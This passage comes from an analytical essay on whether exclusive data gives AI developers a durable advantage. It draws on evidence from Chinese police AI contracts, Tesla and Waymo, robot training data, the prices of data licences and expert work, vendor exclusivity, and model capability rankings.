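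Something else, such as a change in the local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets, to predict unrest. An algorithm selected the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. When the researchers used only the unrest that the weather predicted, they found a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

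It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police who expect trouble buy more AI, so the places with the most AI might have the most protests even if the technology worked. Beraja and colleagues instead studied periods when the weather favoured unrest. In prefectures whose police had bought one standard deviation more AI, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. With a similar increase in both AI and cameras, it was less than half as large. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better local government.

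The estimate for AI alone is not very precise and was only marginally significant in two of the four versions. Also, unlike weather, police purchases do not vary more or less at random, so some unmeasured feature of the places that bought AI could still explain part of the result.

Beraja and colleagues classed a police contract as politically motivated if it followed a quarter of above-median unrest. Within two years of its first such contract, a supplier had released about 10 more products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and about five were commercial. Firms with these contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that won contracts from other public bodies in the same conditions. Exporting was rare, so this roughly tripled the chance.

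The 10 products cannot be compared with the 1.9 in the earlier study, because the 1.9 is an estimate of only what richer data added to a police contract, while the 10 covers everything that came with the contract, including the money. Police contracts led to 9.8 more products than contracts from other public bodies. Controlling for firm size and contract value reduced this difference to 4.0, with a standard error of 3.8. The researchers argue that this adjustment goes too far, because money is one way a contract helps a firm innovate. But removing the effect of money is useful when the question is about data, and the remaining effect is uncertain. An estimate based on unrest predicted from the weather was similar, at 4.1, with a much smaller standard error.

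Together, the two studies describe a feedback loop like the one in web search, but with the state in place of the users. Police pay for software and supply video, suppliers improve their products, and the better products help the police prevent protests, which gives them a reason to buy more. Firms that never won a contract did not seem to suffer, as they released no less software when neighbouring firms or sister companies won one.

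Beraja and colleagues also report that Chinese firms held the top four places in a US government ranking of facial recognition accuracy. But their experiments compare Chinese firms with one another, so they do not measure how much of China's lead over other countries came from police data. Subsidies, engineering talent and a large home market could all have contributed.

### Tesla's recordings and Waymo's service

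Self-driving cars offer a comparison between two companies. Tesla can collect recordings from cars it has sold. It has delivered more than 10 million vehicles, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows*. Its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes while a person watches the road, ready to take over. The system had 1.74 million active subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026).

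Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says Teslas have driven 12 billion miles with FSD, according to *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, a post on the blog of Basenor, which sells car accessories. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported an earlier count of 8.2 billion.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs its own taxi fleet. According to Waymo, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Tesla's total of supervised miles is about 44 times as large. If the amount of driving data determined which company led, Tesla should be well ahead.

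In driverless service, it is well behind:

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles under human supervision | About 12 billion | Not counted here |
| Miles without supervision | Nearly 2 million by September 2026 | 271.3 million by June 2026 |
| Cities with a robotaxi service | 8 in November 2026 | 14 in September 2026 |
| Vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas, November 2026 | 1,302 | 1,297 |
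| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, radar and lidar |

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses. Waymo operates in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, based on the regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

The Texas figures come from Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026), which warns that a registered car is not necessarily in service. Tesla's reach is also smaller than its total of eight cities suggests. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) reports that Tesla often serves only a small part of a city, mostly at low speed, and keeps a safety driver in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area.

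Tesla is growing quickly from this low base. It had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July 2026 and one million by early September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. On 2 December it announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that this total may include miles with a supervisor on board, which would explain why it is so much higher than the two million unsupervised miles Tesla had reported at the end of September.

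Elon Musk told investors in July 2025 that Tesla customers would be able to let their own cars drive unsupervised in some areas by the end of that year. The target is now the second quarter of 2027, and the cars will drive unsupervised only in areas that Tesla's robotaxis already serve.

### Comparing their safety

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its taxis drive most. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death and 82 per cent fewer with any injury. Its taxis had about three crashes with a serious injury or death over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. Chance is unlikely to explain much of that difference, even with a number as small as three. If Waymo's true average over that distance were nine, still 84 per cent below the human figure, the chance of seeing three or fewer would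 be only about 2 per cent.

Waymo did the analysis itself, though it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can check it. Its human benchmark leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that some of the research has been peer reviewed, and that analysts point out the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

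Tesla's safety figures, by contrast, cover a person and a computer driving together, so they do not show how often the car would have crashed without the person. Tesla reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion supervised miles in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles. Carscoops notes that most of those miles are on highways, where crashes are less common than in cities. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman examined the company's November 2025 safety report and concluded that none of its main claims stood up to scrutiny. One problem was that the US cars in Tesla's comparison are more than 12 years old on average.

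Tesla later published results for each type of road, which addresses part of the criticism. EVWire reports reductions in major collisions ranging from 40 per cent on local streets to 69 per cent on arterial roads. These figures may show that the system helps an attentive driver, but a robotaxi operates without one. No published data allow a fair comparison of how safely the two companies' cars drive on their own.

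### Why more recordings have not put Tesla ahead

The two companies differ in much more than data. Jacobs recounts in *Tesla's robotaxi vision faces a reality check from Waymo's head start* that Google began its self-driving project in 2009 and opened a commercial taxi service in Phoenix in 2018. Waymo's additional sensors measure distances that Tesla's software has to work out from camera images. Tesla chose cameras alone to keep its cars cheap, which also let it afford to put recording equipment in millions of them. Its large dataset and simpler sensors result from the same decision, so comparing the two companies cannot separate their effects.

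The car's computing power matters too. Tesla has told owners of cars with the older HW3 computer that their cars will not be able to run the unsupervised version of its self-driving software, however much data Tesla trains it on.

Miles driven are also a poor measure of how much useful data a developer has. A system learns little new from thousands of hours on a clear highway, much as it would from the thousandth web page on the same subject. In supervised driving, the person takes over when things start to go wrong, so the recording shows how a human dealt with the problem. When a taxi without a human driver makes a mistake, its developer can see what the software does next.

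The advantage of a huge fleet should be greatest for rare events. Tesla's *The Future of Transport* advertises that the system has trained on "once-in-a-lifetime" scenarios. At one major collision every 5.3 million miles, Tesla's 12 billion miles would contain about 2,260 collisions, while Waymo's 271 million would contain about 51. Both would contain far more near misses. If the last obstacle to driverless cars is handling many kinds of unusual situations, Tesla has many more examples to learn from.

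Tesla's recent growth could be a sign of this. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles, whereas Tesla announced the same total about a year and a half after starting its robotaxi service. But Tesla started much later, when AI methods and chips were far better, and most of its robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states. If Tesla overtakes Waymo while still using only cameras, the case for its data will be much stronger.

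Waymo offered a large driverless service first, with a small fraction of Tesla's miles. For now, this is good evidence against the claim that the company with the most data wins. Better sensors, detailed maps and years of engineering seem to have substituted for a great deal of data. Data may still be important, since Waymo has exclusive data of its own and a newcomer with no cars on the road would have trouble catching up with either company.

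### Robots

Data for training robots to fold laundry or assemble machines is hard to find on the web. The most direct kind is a demonstration, in which a person guides the robot through a task while it records camera footage and its joint movements. Each hour of demonstration takes at least an hour of a person's time, plus a robot and a place to use it.

Demonstrations are expensive, but developers can buy them. If an hour cost $50 for the operator and equipment, a million hours would cost $50 million. That is more than most universities can afford, but a twentieth of what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on reinforcement learning environments in one year. At that price, a wealthy developer could reproduce a rival's collection if it knew which tasks to record.

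Recordings from robots at work could be a more durable advantage. A company with 10,000 robots working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would collect 20 million hours of recordings annually while customers paid for the robots' work. A developer with no robots in use would have to spend $1 billion a year to collect as many hours through demonstrations. Tesla may be trying to collect data this way with its humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla Mag reports that production has begun on high-volume lines in Fremont.

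But the experience with cars suggests caution about such totals. A factory robot that repeats one movement all day produces many hours of data but very little variety. A smaller collection from hundreds of homes might be more useful for a household robot. Recordings also depend on the machine that made them, since a gripper with two fingers moves differently from a hand with five. A rival's data is therefore less useful to copy, but a company may also have to replace some of its own data when it redesigns its robot.

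There are three partial substitutes for a private collection of robot recordings. Laboratories can pool their recordings, as they have done in the public collection Open X-Embodiment. Developers can also train robots in simulation, where practice is cheap and nothing gets broken. Simulation works better for walking than for handling cloth, liquids or soft food, because small errors in simulated friction or stiffness can make a movement fail in reality. Finally, developers can use the enormous amount of web video of people using their hands. These videos don't show how hard to grip or which motor commands to send, so developers still need some recordings from real robots. A private collection becomes less valuable as robots need fewer of these recordings after learning from simulation and video.

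### Which private data is hard to replace

Data in all these fields is expensive to produce, which keeps out small developers but rarely protects one rich company from another. Private data is harder to match when its holder also has a position that others cannot easily gain, and when simulation cannot reproduce the data.

A developer's access to such data may depend on a physical or legal position. Tesla's position is physical, because it has millions of cars on the road. Another carmaker could build a similar fleet over several years, or a company could use a different technology, as Waymo did. Access to police video depends on a legal position, because a private company cannot put cameras on every street and link them to identity records without the state's permission, however much money it has.

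Health records also cannot be collected from the web. Beraja and colleagues cite a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon for medical AI services, which they say could also help Amazon develop commercial products. Hospital records are expensive to create, the law restricts who may see them, and synthetic text cannot replace them.

Legal control makes data very hard for rivals to obtain, but it also gives governments a choice they do not have with Tesla's recordings. A health service can let one company use its records, several companies or none. Beraja and colleagues warn that giving government data to selected firms could discourage new competitors and slow the whole industry's growth. In these fields, the terms that public bodies set largely determine whether data concentrates power among developers.

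## What developers pay for data, and on what terms

In most of the AI industry, access to data depends on private contracts rather than on decisions by public bodies. The prices and terms of those contracts are evidence of whether developers believe exclusive data will determine which company leads. A developer that believed this would spend a large share of its budget on data and pay extra to keep the same data from its rivals.

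Prices and contracts are better evidence of whether developers can keep data from one another than of how much it improves their models. Essential data can still be cheap, because an owner who can copy it for nothing may sell it to everyone at a low price. Other data, such as Tesla's recordings and the private messages of Meta's users, has no market price because the companies do not sell it.

### Licences for existing text

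In early 2024, Reddit disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. It expected at least $66 million from them in the first year. Reuters reported that Google was paying Reddit about $60 million a year. News Corp's deal with OpenAI averages about $50 million a year. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

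These are small sums for companies of this size, and some of the money buys protection from copyright lawsuits rather than better training data. Radsch found that such deals are almost never exclusive. An owner can license the same archive again at almost no cost, so a buyer who wanted exclusive rights would have to compensate the owner for every sale given up. Because the terms are short, a rival can also bid for new posts and articles within a few years, although a model already trained on the old ones keeps what it learned.

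### Paying experts

Developers spend far more on new material from human experts. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent of that, $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models (large general-purpose models). Mercor's top customers include the rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that by the end of October Mercor's revenue was running at $3 billion a year. In November investors valued the company at $20 billion, according to CNA (2026).

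Mercor's competitors are also large. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts Surge AI's revenue at close to $1 billion a year. Latka, a database of company revenues, lists $1.2 billion for Surge, $1 billion for micro1 and $300 million for Turing, but it seems to mix annual totals with monthly figures multiplied by 12.

Most of this money pays for labour. Mercor's contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of what it bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. If Mercor had something its customers could not get elsewhere, it could presumably charge much more than the cost of the work. Its gross margin was about 27 per cent in 2025 and 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026) of The Information's reporting. Mercor expects a gross margin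 of 56 per cent by 2030. Such a rise could mean expert data had become harder to replace, but it could also come from selling the same finished datasets to more buyers.

For now, a rich developer could hire similar experts itself. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. So the skill to run such projects may be scarcer than the knowledge those projects collect.

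### Environments and tasks

The price of a reinforcement learning environment depends on its complexity. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000, though a few very complex programming tasks cost as much as $20,000. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites. At $20,000 each, 300 would cost $6 million.

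Developers often spend more on training with a task than on buying it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. This gives developers a reason to pay for good tasks, since a faulty one wastes the compute as well as the purchase price.

Developers can also make programming tasks from public code. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. An automated process kept the changes that fixed failing tests without breaking others, which left 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 programming tasks from GitHub. Buying that many at $1,000 each would have cost about $25 million. Private code still has value, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups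 just to turn their code into environments.

Nobody outside the industry knows the total spent on environments. In 2025, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over a year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, estimated Anthropic's spending with vendors of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year. The two figures may cover different periods and kinds of environment, and the larger one describes a plan rather than actual spending. Still, they differ by a factor of at least ten, so the $1 billion is best treated as an upper estimate for that year.

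### Data spending against compute spending

Developers spend far more on compute than on data. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute spending at about $16 billion in 2025, with $50 billion planned for 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

| Spending | Amount per year | Compared with OpenAI's planned compute |
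|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 plan | $50 billion | 100% |
| Anthropic's compute, third quarter of 2026, annualised | Nearly $40 billion | 80% |
| Mercor's gross revenue from all customers, October 2026, annualised | $3 billion | 6% |
| Environments, sum Anthropic reportedly discussed | More than $1 billion | 2% |
| Reddit's licences, minimum expected for 2024 | $66 million | 0.1% |
| News Corp's licence to OpenAI, yearly average | $50 million | 0.1% |

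Anthropic offers the clearest comparison of compute and data spending at a single company. Its compute bill was around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. If it did spend $1 billion on environments over roughly the same period, it spent about 19 times as much on compute. Environments are not its only data cost, but Epoch AI's breakdown of its 2025 spending puts an upper limit on the total for that year. Of $9.7 billion in expenses, $6.8 billion went on compute, which left $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else. Even if all of that $2.9 billion had gone on data, Anthropic would have spent more than twice as much on compute.

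Data also looks cheap relative to compute across the whole market. The eight data companies on Latka's list have combined revenue of about $6.2 billion. If OpenAI and Anthropic had bought everything those companies sold, it would have cost them about 7 per cent of what they now spend on compute in a year.

These ratios count against the idea that developers compete mainly for data, but they don't refute it. If an extra dollar spent on data improved a model much more than an extra dollar spent on compute, a sensible developer would shift spending to data until the gains were equal. Developers still spend most of their money on compute, so either more data wouldn't help that much, or they can't buy good data quickly enough. The interviews by Barber and Denain support the second explanation, since one founder said that only the difficulty of producing enough good tasks kept the company from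 earning more.

Some of what developers spend on compute is also spending on data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about 10 per cent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments and other work, including generating synthetic data.

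### The price of keeping data from rivals

The four- to fivefold premium for an exclusive environment could mean that exclusivity is very valuable, but it could equally be what a vendor needs to make up for lost sales. Once an environment is built, selling it again costs almost nothing, so a vendor that expected four or five customers would want four or five times the price from one.

Large developers can easily afford exclusivity. Suppose a company buys 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each. The set costs $10 million without exclusivity and about $45 million with it. Training on the tasks takes another $24 million of compute, bringing the totals to $34 million and $69 million, so exclusivity roughly doubles the full cost. Even the higher total is less than 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's annualised compute spending. A large developer that still buys without exclusivity probably expects to lose little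 when rivals have the same tasks, or expects rivals to get similar ones anyway.

Sources differ on how often developers choose exclusivity. Kourabi and Patel say that most environment start-ups keep their products private and sell them under exclusive contracts. But Forbes' *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* describes a profitable trade in "off-the-shelf" datasets that vendors sell to many buyers. Both accounts can be true, because the start-ups are mostly tiny and have one to three customers, while the off-the-shelf trade involves large firms such as Surge and Mercor. Developers probably reserve exclusivity for work they designed themselves and accept non-exclusive terms for more standard products.

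An exclusive contract also covers the product but not the skill of the people who made it. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* points out that a vendor barred from reselling its replica of PowerPoint can build another for a competitor without repeating its early mistakes. Surge advertises that the experts who do its work for frontier developers also build the environments it offers to others.

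According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic is often the first customer of a new environment company and gives it an exclusive contract, but it works with more than a dozen vendors and probably wants many of them in the market so that prices fall. Having many vendors also makes it easier for rivals to buy environments, which Anthropic seems to accept.

Developers that want secrecy can collect data in-house. OpenAI is building an internal team for human data, and xAI has hired its own tutors from the start. Barber and Denain heard that developers do this both to avoid paying vendors' profit margins and to keep their training priorities confidential. In-house collection is probably the form of hoarding that most deserves attention, because outsiders can't see its cost or contents and no vendor can resell the data.

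### Meta and Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, then one of the largest data suppliers to Meta's competitors. Scale's revenue exceeded $1.4 billion in 2024. If a developer could cut rivals off from data by controlling a major supplier, the effect should have appeared after this deal.

Scale's customers left instead. According to Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end the relationship because rival developers feared that technical and strategic information would leak. Kourabi and Patel say that several developers mostly stopped using Scale so that Meta could not see which data they wanted most. Surge, Mercor and others took over much of the work. Reed's *Why is Meta turning to Scale AI rivals Surge and Mercor?* reports that Meta's own researchers soon doubted the quality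 of Scale's data and began to rely more on Surge and Mercor.

This is good evidence that no single vendor of expert data is a bottleneck. It is less useful for judging whether Meta could have hoarded the data, because Meta may have wanted Scale's managers more than its datasets. Several of them, including chief executive Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta's new AI laboratory. Scale's customers also showed that they cared enough about keeping their plans secret to leave a large supplier.

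### Selling to both sides

Developers keep their plans secret but still share suppliers with Chinese competitors. ChinaTalk found at least nine American data companies that sell to Chinese developers, in a trade worth roughly half a billion dollars a year. Forbes cites industry sources for a similar figure and says that six Chinese laboratories account for it. ChinaTalk describes reports that some Chinese laboratories buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products work. This saves them from testing bad environments, which uses a lot of scarce computing power.

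AfterQuery, one of these vendors, reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China. For Mercor, the share was 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who say that the company plans to open an office in Asia next year and to seek more customers there, including Chinese model developers. The founders of micro1 and Scale have criticised Mercor for selling to China, and its chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as Kulikova reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. (Both critics founded companies that compete with Mercor.)

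Vendors have a strong reason to sell widely and soon, since a task loses value as models learn to solve it. Kourabi and Patel believe that environments from Surge contributed greatly to two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. This is their judgement, as nobody has published a comparison of either model with and without the purchased data. If they are right, the data market both makes data important and spreads it among developers.

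Governments could restrict this trade against vendors' wishes. An article in Lawfare urges the White House to extend existing rules against selling Americans' personal data to China to cover AI training data. Such a rule would give American developers as a group exclusive access to that data, which few of them have bought on their own.

### The breach at Mercor

On 30 March 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code, video interviews and candidates' personal details. The seller allegedly asked $1 million for the data, and was willing to sell it more than once. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Mercor was then paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, which is more than the asking price for the data.

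It is unclear how much training data the thieves obtained, and Mercor says the effects on customers and contractors were "very limited". The low price may mean that the files held little of value to developers, or that the thieves could not sell openly to companies with reputations to protect. A supplier that works for several developers is an attractive target because one break-in could expose data from all of them and show what each is trying to improve.

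Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach and later made the suspension indefinite, but OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. Mercor's annualised revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion over the following months. In July it also bought Deeptune, a reinforcement learning environment maker that Mercor's chief executive had invested in (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Most of Mercor's large customers apparently cared more about getting data quickly than about the risk that someone else would get it too, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that keeping this data secret determines who wins the AI race.

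### The closing of the public web

Expert data spreads through shared vendors, but text on the web is becoming harder to collect. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined the sites behind C4, a public dataset drawn from Common Crawl. It found that, over a single year, site owners had told AI crawlers to stay away from sources that supplied more than 5 per cent of C4's text. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was more than 28 per cent.

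Crawlers could ignore those instructions. Cloudflare's default blocking, which started with new customers in July 2025, is harder to get around. Cloudflare also introduced a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page they collect. By December it had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots, according to its chief executive. That count indicates the scale of the blocking but doesn't measure how much text developers lost, because a blocked crawler may try the same page many times.

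Blocking affects some developers more than others. Cloudflare reported in January 2026 that over two months Google's crawler had reached almost twice as many pages on its network as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and about three times as many as Meta's. Site owners rarely block Google because they depend on it for visitors. Cloudflare has a financial interest here because it sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, but few other companies can measure how many pages each crawler reaches.

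Owners of large platforms are also limiting access to their services. Kourabi and Patel report that Google has reduced how fast outsiders can collect material from products such as Gmail, which makes it harder to build copies of them for training. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its shopping site and sued the AI search company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Kourabi and Patel expect Google, Meta, Microsoft and X to close their services as far as competition law allows. These companies can still train on activity in their own products, subject to privacy law and their promises to users.

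Paid crawling would favour companies that collected text early. If every site charged a tenth of a cent per page, a newcomer that wanted all 250 billion pages in Google's index would owe $250 million, while an established developer would pay only for new or changed pages. At one cent per page, the newcomer would owe $2.5 billion. Common Crawl limits this advantage for older text, and most developers would want only the better pages. The main effect should be on recent material, such as news, discussions of new software and current prices.

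### Do data markets keep entry open?

*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that a promising company can buy the data it needs if investors will fund it. Abbott and Marar treat the price of data as an ordinary start-up cost, like the price of machinery, and say data owners have an incentive to sell to large and small customers alike. The paper lists independent developers that had raised the money, including Anthropic with $5 billion, Aleph Alpha with $641 million and Mistral with $553 million.

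The market for expert data fits this argument well. Mercor sells to the leading developers and to newer ones such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. When Meta bought a stake in Scale, other vendors took Scale's place. Start-ups can also download training environments from an open collection run by Prime Intellect.

But the same price is a heavier burden for a small company. The $10 million set of 10,000 tasks equals about 0.03 per cent of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, so the same set would have cost 7 per cent of that, and an exclusive version about a third. Small developers can buy data that is also sold to their competitors, but they can't often afford exclusive rights.

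Large buyers also influence what vendors make. Mercor gets 91 per cent of its revenue from model makers, so it has good reason to build what the biggest ones ask for. It would find it hard to refuse if they all began to demand exclusivity, though there is no sign yet that they have.

The argument is weakest where nobody sells the data. Kourabi and Patel point out that Google owns Docs, Sheets and Drive, so it doesn't need imitations of them, and that it can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. A start-up can pay for an imitation spreadsheet and hire accountants to write tasks for it, but it can't buy Google's usage records. In January 2026 Google's advantage was still mostly potential, and Kourabi and Patel thought internal politics was holding Google back more than technology.

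Abbott and Marar also define a barrier to entry narrowly, counting a cost as one only if it keeps competitors out in a way that leaves consumers worse off than government intervention would. A market with room for only three or four developers might have no barriers to entry under this definition, because each developer could serve customers well at low prices. People who worry about concentrated power would still object to such a market because so few companies would control advanced AI, whatever they charged.

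## Do the developers with the most data lead, and do their leads last?

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top places on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), although they had almost no data comparable to the private stores of Google and Meta when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Google had two decades of searches and the world's largest video site, and Meta had the posts of billions of people. If large private stores of data decided who leads in AI, Google and Meta should now be in front.

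### Old data and current rankings

The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little under four weeks of progress at the frontier.

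The table compares what each developer owned before the current race with its score on a list that Epoch AI published in late May 2026.

| Developer | Private data before the race | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Searches, YouTube, Gmail, Maps | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 156.6 |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 155.1 |
| Alibaba | Shopping records | Qwen 3.6 Max, April 2026 | 150.2 |
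| xAI | Posts on X | Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 |
| Microsoft | Bing, LinkedIn, GitHub, Office | Relied mostly on OpenAI's models | – |
| OpenAI | Little | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Anthropic | Little | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 156.2 |
| Moonshot | Little | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Z.ai | Little | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 149.9 |
| DeepSeek | Little | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 |

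The four scored companies with large data stores average 152.3 points, and the five without average 152.7. Without Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are older than the other models, the averages are 154.0 and 154.3. The gap by nationality is much larger, with the American companies averaging 154.9 and the Chinese ones 149.5. Nine companies are too few for a proper statistical test, and each score is uncertain by several points. But if old data stores determined which companies lead, even this crude comparison should show some sign of it.

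Newer scores give a similar picture. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and a week later Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly drawn level. (GPT-6 Astra's own score had meanwhile risen to 169. Epoch AI refits the whole scale as results come in, so scores from different months are not exactly comparable.)

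Google did take first place on another scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in October. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon 59 points, Claude Opus 5.5 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Meta's Muse Wonder 50. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon in November with 65 points.

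### Cases that fit the claim and cases that do not

Google is the best case for the claim that the developers with the most data lead. It had the richest mix of data, fell behind when ChatGPT appeared, and has been at or near the top since early 2025. But Google also designs its own AI chips, and its researchers invented the transformer, so it might have done equally well with less data.

By the estimates of Villalobos and colleagues, Meta holds about twice as much raw text as the indexed web. Yet its model Muse Spark scored four points lower than the model OpenAI released two weeks later, a gap equal to over three months of progress at the usual pace. Meta can't use much of its data, partly because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company can't read them. The comparison is therefore better evidence of whether owning data brings a lead than of how much the data would help if Meta were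 free to train on all of it.

xAI is harder to explain away, because it had X's posts and enormous computing power as well. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, over seven times as many as GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 2.6 points more. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 five months after it, with less than a hundredth of the compute. Posts on X may simply be poor training material, as Villalobos and colleagues suspected of social media in general.

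Microsoft does not lead in programming, even though it owns GitHub, where programmers keep much of the world's code, including private projects. On the software engineering version of the ECI in September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164, while on mathematics GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170. This pattern fits DePue's view that developers pull ahead in the fields where they deliberately collect data. The lead in programming probably came from tasks and graders that developers built or bought after the race began, rather than from an existing archive like GitHub.

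These companies differ in other ways, including how much they spend on compute. Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about ninetyfold since 2023, when it was $433 million, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. That gap could account for most of the difference between the American and Chinese scores in the table.

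The richest developers also hire the most sought-after people. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI also benefited from starting early. It had spent years on large language models before most of the companies in the table took them seriously, and ChatGPT then brought it a vast number of users. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that a developer could reach the front without an existing store of data. But neither company was short of private data by 2026, so their success doesn't show that a developer could stay there without collecting more.

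### Compute and "secret sauce"

A regression can separate some of these influences. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

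Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses, and c is its training compute. The term δ depends on when the model came out, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term ν is the same for every model from one developer and captures whatever that developer does better or worse than small developers with the same compute. The term ε covers the remaining variation, which is specific to the individual model.

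The estimate for β is 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute would take a model from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. Raising 10 to the power of a developer's ν/β gives a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute a small developer would need for the same score. The published coefficients give the following multipliers.

| Developer | Large private store before the race? | Compute multiplier |
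|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 60 |
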